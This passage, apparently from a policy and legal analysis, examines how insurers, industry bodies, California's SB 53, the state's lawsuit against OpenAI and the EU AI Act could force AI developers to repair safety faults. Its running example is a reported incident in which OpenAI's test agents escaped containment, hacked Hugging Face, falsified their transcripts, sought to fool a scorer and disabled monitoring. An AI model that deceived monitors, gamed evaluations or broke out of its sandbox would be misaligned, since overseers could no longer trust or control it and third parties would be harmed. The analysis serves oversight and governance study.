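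AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and the two-company example suggested how that can discourage repairs. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Victor doubts that many AI companies would lend key employees to inspect their rivals or risk exposing their intellectual property. He thinks enough engineers care about safety that an inspection body could hire its own staff if it offered good salaries. AI developers have shown some willingness to cooperate. Taha reports in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that the three companies were planning a self-regulatory body in September. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the leading developers of forming a "cartel".

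INPO is now having trouble recruiting newer companies. Nine took part in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, but by April 2026 only one of them had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho it was "too early" to commit. Many of these companies have nothing to inspect yet, and INPO was in talks with others. Still, they are commercial start-ups trying to build quickly, so they resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do.

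The utilities also feared that one more accident would ruin them all. AI developers have some reason to fear the same. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, and an industry-wide inquiry by the FTC became public in September. But investors don't seem to expect one company's failures to ruin the rest. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that Anthropic's share offering, which followed a summer of incidents at several developers, reportedly drew orders for six times the available shares. Customers who lose confidence in one developer can also move to another, so a developer may even gain business from a rival's incident. A disaster could change this. Barnett and King found that accidents at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis in their industry than before it.

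### What insurers could demand

An insurer can demand proof of a repair without any new law, and refuse cover or charge more if the developer doesn't provide it. Some insurers now ask AI companies for model cards, test results and rules on human oversight. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, discusses the practice in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). What a company tells its insurer can become a warranty, a promise on which the cover depends. If a developer promised that it monitored every training run but missed one, the insurer might refuse to pay.

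The big developers can't buy nearly enough insurance for this to matter much yet. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report, cites insurers who put the largest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models that pays at most $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

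If a policy has a low payout limit, the insurer can offer only a small discount for fixing a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and that fixing a fault would halve that chance. If the policy covered all the damage, the repair would cut the insurer's expected payments from $20 million to $10 million a year, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to $10 million for proof of the repair. If the policy paid at most $50 million, the repair would cut expected payments from $1 million to $500,000, and the discount could be at most $500,000. The developer would save the other $9.5 million in expected losses, but it might underestimate that saving, and the insurer would have little reason to check the repair.

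Insurers are cautious partly because one faulty model could produce many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Many insurers are therefore excluding AI risks from their policies. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in insurers' filings for general business policies across 49 states by mid-2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest standard exclusion removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but those businesses may press developers to prevent failures they can't insure against.

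David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has suggested that insurance could help enforce the Accord. If a developer's staff reported a safety problem internally, he said, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's directors. Directors who faced paying damages themselves would want the problem fixed, but they might also prefer that nobody wrote it down, as happens when lawyers get involved early in an investigation. An insurer could reduce that temptation by withdrawing cover only if the company missed an agreed deadline for fixing the problem.

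### The regulator behind the industry body

Philadelphia Electric was able to ignore INPO for years, but it needed the NRC's permission to run a reactor. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and suggest that industry self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill took a similar view in 2010, when it was considering a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal reports that its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body in addition to strong federal regulation.

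No American agency licenses frontier models, but the government can act suddenly, as developers know from the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* objects that the Accord doesn't explain when or on what grounds the government may intervene. A developer can't easily work out which repairs would keep officials away, whereas a utility can find most of the NRC's requirements in its licence and the regulations. Victor thinks the US government has lost the ability to intervene credibly, whichever party holds the White House.

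The planned industry body could fill part of this gap if the government backed it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed it in July and modelled it on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's tests before selling a model in the United States. It could then refuse to pass a model until the developer had repaired a known fault, much as the NRC kept Peach Bottom closed. But a test before release would miss models that developers use only internally, including the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

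## American law: incident reports, audits and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

One American law already covers models that stay inside a company, which tests before release would miss. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents, and the state's attorney general can sue large developers that don't. But when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in November, he relied on much older laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices.

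### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

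A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to.

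These rules don't require a developer to fix the problems it reports, so one that files by the fifteenth day and changes nothing has still met its reporting duty. The form has no question about what the company has changed. The Office must review each report, but the act gives it no power to order a repair or inspect one.

Outsiders will learn little from the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly summary for the governor and legislature, with the details anonymised and combined. The summary won't identify the companies that had incidents, so nobody outside the government could use it to track whether a company fixes the problem.

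The penalty applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. Only the attorney general can sue for it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, so Hugging Face could not have used the act to demand changes at OpenAI.

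### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each with what investigators and OpenAI have published about July.

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face intrusion | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | Agents copied code and credentials; nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
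| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | A cyberattack without human oversight is a listed cause, but the known harm was far smaller | Almost certainly not |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
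| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents made their transcripts show false commands and looked for ways to fool the scorer | Arguable |

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) treats the intrusion as outside the law and reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this a mistake. The intrusion does fall outside the first three kinds, but the fourth is less clear. ExploitGym was not designed to test whether models would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. False transcripts could also mislead a monitor. OpenAI could answer that the agents had made only small trials of this, that the scorer was not part of its safety monitoring, and that nothing the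 agents did made a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion materially more likely.

A cautious company would have filed anyway. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, so the deadline would have been August 4. By then it had announced the incident, so the report would have added little.

A report in June could have been much more useful. By late that month, staff knew that agents were using OpenAI's package service to reach other systems. But nobody had been hurt, and OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the agents had deceived anyone. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after serious harm, so it doesn't cover the early faults that a developer could still fix easily.

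OpenAI asked for a stricter law in August, although it had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's own security. These amendments would have covered ExploitGym. They would require a developer to notice an escape, and perhaps to prevent one, but they would not require anyone to check the repair afterwards.

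### How a company's own promises can become a duty to repair

SB 53 contains an indirect duty to repair. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company responds to critical safety incidents, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. A developer that breaks its own framework can face the $1 million penalty.

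Suppose a framework promises that after any escape from a sandbox, engineers will close the route and a separate team will try that route again before testing resumes. The company closes the route but restarts its tests two days later without the separate team's check. The attorney general could show the judge the promise and the date of the restart, and wouldn't have to prove that the sandbox was unsafe, which could take months of expert testimony.

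The weakness is that developers choose the wording of their promises. A promise to "take appropriate steps" after an incident gives a court almost nothing to enforce, so a developer that wants to stay out of court has a reason to promise little. A company may also drop a demanding promise, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 requires the company only to publish the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days.

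The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. Announcing a repair that nobody has made could therefore be risky. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a manager who relied on a careful internal test would probably be safe even if the repair later failed, though one who relied on a spreadsheet of names might not be.

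Someone still has to discover the false statement or broken promise. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company had substantially followed its own safety plan, then sent the attorney general a summary. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

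They kept protections for whistleblowers, one of which comes closer than anything else in the act to requiring developers to follow up a finding. A large developer must give certain staff an anonymous way to report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It must then update the person every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. Its officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter. An engineer who reported a fault could therefore tell whether management had acted and, if it hadn't, take the matter to the attorney general with legal protection.

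These provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The on-call staff of June 27 might qualify, but a programmer who came across the agents' message board in May might not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the programmer if they reported to the government something they reasonably believed was illegal.

### Audits in three states

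New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess frontier developers and publish yearly reports. An office with permanent staff could ask developers one year about faults it had found the year before.

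Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Each audit would be a natural time to retest earlier fixes, although some of the models will no longer be in use by then.

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems. By default, the laws would take effect on January 1, 2027. Common standards could settle who counts as an independent auditor, which the White House Accord left open.

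The federal government could still override all these laws. According to the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta and other officials fought a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Congress rejected in July 2025. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to some federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a federal statute can override one, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

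SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. No comprehensive federal law exists yet. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes that a bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in November.

### What California claims

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month. He said he would determine whether developers should be "held legally accountable" for cyberattacks by their models, including attacks during testing (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

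The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). It names the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing amount to a public nuisance, a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The second is that the company broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

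The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying that OpenAI had actually developed "dangerous models that fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and attack third parties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

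Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and IBTimes UK stresses that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count might treat an agent that opened a forbidden web page the same as one that stole passwords. But The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that Bonta's office described the intrusion as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", which suggests something more serious than OpenAI's admission does. His office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how many resembled the July attack.

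OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), a broadcast interview, reports that he denied OpenAI had stonewalled and said it had found no other incident as severe. The state disagrees and cites agents that entered an Australian government health-statistics portal in June.

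Anthropic, Google and Meta had similar failures, as Pusateri suggests, and California has not sued them. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. OpenAI's case was also larger and followed several earlier warnings. OpenAI's objection to unequal treatment supports investigating the other companies, but is unlikely to work as a defence.

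### What the state has to prove

The deception claim is probably the easier one. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any customer believed them or that OpenAI meant to mislead. Much will depend on how specific the statements were. Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, as saying that "safety is our highest priority", a claim no court could easily test. A court could more easily test a statement that staff watch every experiment, because OpenAI admitted in August that its automatic monitors had not covered the evaluations in this incident.

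OpenAI may argue that it was talking about research, not advertising a product. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Nike in 2002. In press releases and letters, Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that these statements could count as commercial speech because Nike was addressing potential customers and making factual claims about its own business. ChatGPT's customers might likewise care whether OpenAI can control its models.

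Deception law can also enforce a voluntary promise in this way. A company that signed the White House Accord and falsely told customers it had fixed its monitoring could face a claim like Bonta's. But, as with frameworks under SB 53, a company that makes only vague promises is harder to catch.

The nuisance claim is more ambitious. California has to show that OpenAI created or helped to create a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Florida's attorney general had applied the same approach to ChatGPT in June, in another case against the company. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the approach unusual.

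California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims against manufacturers before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the liability of three companies for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was poisonous. The companies later paid $305 million for the clean-up. But in 2021 a judge in Orange County ruled for four makers of opioid painkillers because the local governments suing them had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically unjustified prescriptions.

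OpenAI has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the state should have little trouble tying the company to that intrusion. The state will find it harder to show that a considerable number of people suffered or faced the same interference, because most Californians noticed nothing in July. It can point to the other organisations that OpenAI's agents entered, and it argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. Barmann reports that the state also cites the danger to power grids, hospitals and banks in its complaint. A judge might accept that a danger can be a nuisance before it injures anyone, but would want evidence that this danger was real.

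To get an injunction, the state must also persuade the judge that the conduct is likely to continue or recur. OpenAI will describe its repairs, but Bonta can reply that a model reached the internet again in September, after the company published its plan. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring.

### What the court could impose

The state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. The count could be much larger if the judge based it on misleading statements and the people who received them. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, the courts counted brochures and other communications separately, at $1,250 each.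 The total after an appeal was about $302 million.

IBTimes UK says the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. Those profits may be hard to establish, since most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold.

The injunction matters most for repairs. *California Sues OpenAI After That Hugging Face Rogue Hacking Incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Bonta wants better monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and applied for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

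An injunction against OpenAI would have to set duties that somebody could check. A judge can't enforce an order to "monitor adequately", because the two sides would disagree about what it required. The order might forbid OpenAI to test its models' hacking skills on a computer connected to the internet, require staff to stop an agent within 30 minutes of a serious alert unless they could rule out danger, and make the company pay an outside team to attack its sandboxes every quarter. OpenAI already aims to do some of this, but under an injunction it could no longer relax those rules on its own when they became expensive.

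Judges who lack software expertise can appoint people who have it, as in the federal antitrust case against Microsoft. The final judgment of 2002 set up a technical committee of three software experts, one chosen by the government side, one by Microsoft and the third by the other two. Microsoft paid for the committee, which could interview employees and read source code, and had staff working on the company's campus. The judgment also required Microsoft to give competitors usable documentation of how its systems communicated. When the documentation was late and incomplete, the court extended parts of the judgment, which expired in 2011.

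A similar committee at OpenAI could retry the old attack after a repair. It would have to work faster than Microsoft's did, and the order should cover testing and the handling of alerts, because these continue from one model to the next.

The Unfair Competition Law's own penalties for disobeying an injunction are modest. An intentional violation costs up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so one violation that lasted all year would cost at most about $2.2 million. OpenAI would have more reason to worry that the judge might hold it in contempt or issue a stricter order.

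Any injunction is some way off. In California a defendant normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond. OpenAI will probably file a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss claims that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. The nuisance claim is more likely than the unfair competition claim to be dismissed at that stage. If either claim survives, the two sides move to discovery, in which each can demand documents and question the other's witnesses under oath. A judge would then decide the unfair competition claim without a jury. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened", which might come long before an injunction. Myrow warns that the public may not get that account if the parties settle before trial.

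A settlement could still produce repairs. OpenAI could agree to an injunction without admitting wrongdoing, and the state would avoid the risk of losing its nuisance claim. But unless the public could see the terms and the results of any checks, OpenAI's word would again be the main evidence that it had fixed the faults.

### When a post-mortem becomes evidence

Some of Bonta's best material comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The company published the dates of the early warnings, the failure of its July repair and the gap in its monitoring. A company's own statements are generally admissible against it in court, so Bonta may be able to use OpenAI's concession that early signals "should have" led to an earlier response. The Associated Press reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's research on how more capable models become harder to supervise.

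To encourage repairs, California's law of evidence bars a plaintiff from using a safety measure taken after an incident to prove that the defendant was negligent or otherwise at fault. But the plaintiff may use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible. The rule also doesn't clearly protect a published analysis of what went wrong, so OpenAI may face less legal risk from building a new sandbox than from publicly explaining why it needed one.

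In aviation, by contrast, federal law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still obtain maintenance records and question mechanics, but they must prove the cause of a crash themselves. The rule lets engineers speak to the NTSB with less fear that its report will decide a case against their employer. The Microsoft judgment similarly barred the government from using the technical committee's findings as evidence in enforcement proceedings.

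Google published much less about its own intrusions, and news reports don't mention any state suing it over them. A lawyer comparing the two cases might well advise a client to publish less in its next post-mortem.

Withholding information also carries risks once a state begins to investigate. According to a CyberScoop report cited by The Vanguard USA, California's complaint dismisses OpenAI's subpoena answers as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI's reluctance to give the state information appears to have contributed to the lawsuit. The main allegation of deception concerns what OpenAI said about its controls before people learned of the failures, and a more secretive company could have made the same statements.

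A state could keep most of the benefits of both candour and enforcement by protecting a developer's analysis of an incident but not the underlying facts. A developer that promptly gave an investigator a full account of the causes would know that nobody could use it to seek penalties, though prosecutors could still demand logs, messages and testimony. A developer that left out something important would lose the protection, so publishing a few blog posts would not be enough to qualify.

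### The agreements with two attorneys general

Bonta had influence over OpenAI before the intrusion because a nonprofit controls it. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* describes the special powers of California and Delaware over nonprofits like OpenAI's, which is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. When OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business in 2025 to raise money more easily, the two states' attorneys general told its board that the plan was "subject to review" to protect the charitable mission, as Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports.

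Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, used their review of OpenAI's reorganisation to press for safety. In September 2025, after reports linking ChatGPT to several deaths, they wrote to the company that their offices would enforce safe deployment. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) notes that they could complicate or even halt the reorganisation. Bonta didn't prescribe particular repairs, telling the newspaper that "we leave it to them for the how."

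In October 2025 the two officials let the plan go ahead after OpenAI accepted conditions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee kept its authority over the whole company. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not be a director of the business but may attend its board meetings and see the board's papers. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

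Under the agreement, the committee that oversaw the response to the Hugging Face intrusion could have demanded better repairs. Whether it could have stopped the test is less clear, because the agreement mentions halting a release and the main model was for internal use. The committee would have had to rely on its more general power to require safety measures. OpenAI hasn't reported that the committee used either power after July.

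The attorneys general have also lost their strongest leverage. While the reorganisation was pending, OpenAI needed their approval, so it had good reason to accept their terms quickly. Now the attorneys general would have to go to court to enforce the agreements. Bonta can still demand records from a charity that operates in California, so he could ask what the committee knew when OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August. News accounts of his lawsuit don't mention a claim that OpenAI broke the 2025 conditions.

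### Other states and the federal government

A group of 15 states has taken a more limited step. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the group's demand for accountability after the intrusion, and Myrow reports that the states told OpenAI to preserve its Hugging Face records. The demand doesn't oblige OpenAI to repair anything. But a company that destroys relevant evidence when it expects a lawsuit risks penalties from the court, so continuing routine deletions after such a demand is risky.

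The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has wider reach. It is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. The FTC can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand. Federal law, like California law, forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. The FTC can order a company to stop them and to set up a security programme that outsiders inspect.

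The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under its general powers over deception. It has to get an order first, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011 Twitter settled charges that it had misled users about its security by accepting an order that required outside assessments every two years. In 2022 it paid $150 million after the government accused it of breaking that order by using phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertisements. A few months later Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, alleged that the company had never complied with the 2011 order. If he was right, a decade of outside assessments had failed to establish whether the company had made the required changes.

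Myrow notes that FTC investigations can take years. An order against one developer would bind only that developer, but an industry-wide inquiry could lead to similar orders against several. Each developer would then have less reason to fear being the only one to spend time and money on repairs.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. A letter from a senator has no legal force, as Casar's exchange with Anthropic showed, but a Senate committee can vote to issue a subpoena, and the full Senate can go to court to enforce it. Neither the committee nor the full Senate can order OpenAI to change its systems, but a committee could question the staff who were on call on June 27 under oath about why they let the evaluation continue.

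## The European Union: powers to demand changes to a model

The European Commission can demand changes from a developer and fine it for refusing, without first persuading a judge, as California's attorney general must do to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. The AI Act gives the Commission these powers, and its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which the Commission shares enforcement with the member states. National authorities supervise most AI products other than general-purpose models.

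The strictest rules apply to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms these providers must address, including loss of control and cyber offence. Both terms fit the July incident at Hugging Face.

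### From a report to a fine

Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to secure their models against intruders. They must also tell the AI Office "without undue delay" about serious incidents and "possible corrective measures". A European report must therefore discuss repairs, which California doesn't require. But the company may never take the measures it reports, and Article 55 doesn't require anyone to check those it does take.

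Under the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act (2026), the Commission can request information (Article 91), conduct evaluations (Article 92), request measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

| Step | What triggers it | What the company must do | What the company may contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report (55) | A serious incident | Report it, with possible corrective measures | Whether the event meets the definition |
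| Request for information (91) | The Commission needs it to assess compliance, or the Act's scientific panel makes a substantiated request | Answer completely by the deadline | Whether the Commission needs the information for that purpose |
| Evaluation (92) | The answers are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk in the EU | Give access to the model, including source code on request | The reasons for the request and its scope |
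| Measures (93) | The Commission finds them necessary and appropriate | Comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Whether the evidence justifies the measure |
| Fine (101) | An intentional or negligent breach, or failure to cooperate with an earlier step | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The preliminary findings, then the fine itself in the Court of Justice |

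Before a request or a measure, the AI Office may, but need not, hold formal talks with the company, called a "structured dialogue". A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can impose those fines even if it never proves that the company broke a safety rule. It is unsettled whether a company could ask a court to cancel the request before any fine.

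An evaluation could check some repairs. If a developer claims to have trained a model to stop when it reaches a real company's systems, independent experts appointed by the Commission could put the model in that situation and see what it does. They would find it harder to check a sandbox or an on-call rota, because Article 92 provides for access to the model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or other technical means, and doesn't mention visits to the developer's offices. An API can't show who answers an alert at night, but the Commission could ask for the alert records under Article 91.

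Article 93 calls the Commission's demands "requests", although refusing one can lead to a fine. It lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a broader power to make a provider comply with its obligations. On a literal reading, the Commission could require safety repairs only after an evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It could demand that a model be restricted or withdrawn without meeting that condition, but a court would probably want strong evidence for such a drastic step. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

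A company also has a right to be heard before the Commission imposes a measure. EU product-safety rules that apply here give the company at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

During the structured dialogue, a company can offer its own remedy for a systemic risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is the closest the Act comes to closing a case. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, where companies have long settled cases by making commitments. In 2009, for example, Microsoft promised to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers. A Windows update later left out the screen offering this choice for about 14 months, and some 15 million users never saw it. The Commission, which had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance, fined the company €561 million in 2013.

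An AI developer's commitment would need an outside check for the same reason. There is also some doubt about whether the Commission could fine a developer for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure that the Commission "requested", and a company could argue that it had volunteered the commitment.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the penalty for a violation of SB 53. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

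### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't define "undue delay", but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on July 10, 2025, sets deadlines. Its Safety and Security chapter, meant for providers of systemic-risk models, requires a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The company must update that report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

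The first report covers the basic facts, such as the dates, the harm, the model involved, the chain of events and the company's response so far. The root-cause analysis, which can come later, must describe the model outputs that led to the incident, what contributed to them, and any failure of the safeguards. The company must also report related patterns from its monitoring, including near misses. In a case like OpenAI's, a company that answered frankly would probably have to mention the warnings of May and June.

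These reports would give the AI Office much more information than California's short form provides. But the company decides when an incident is "resolved", and nobody else has to confirm it. One developer might count the 60 days from when it closes the route its agents used, and another from when it has retrained the model.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went far beyond the Act.

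Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't replace the law. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under Article 55. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which hasn't signed, must still report serious incidents involving any systemic-risk model it supplies in Europe, but it hasn't promised to do so within a fixed number of days or to explain the root cause. A signatory that misses a Code deadline probably doesn't break the Act just by doing so, but it would struggle to argue that the delay was not "undue".

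### A break-in from California

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer in San Francisco discovers that agents in an internal test entered the servers of a parcel company in Rotterdam, copied customers' addresses and stopped the sorting machines for two days. The developer sells other models in Europe and has signed the Code.

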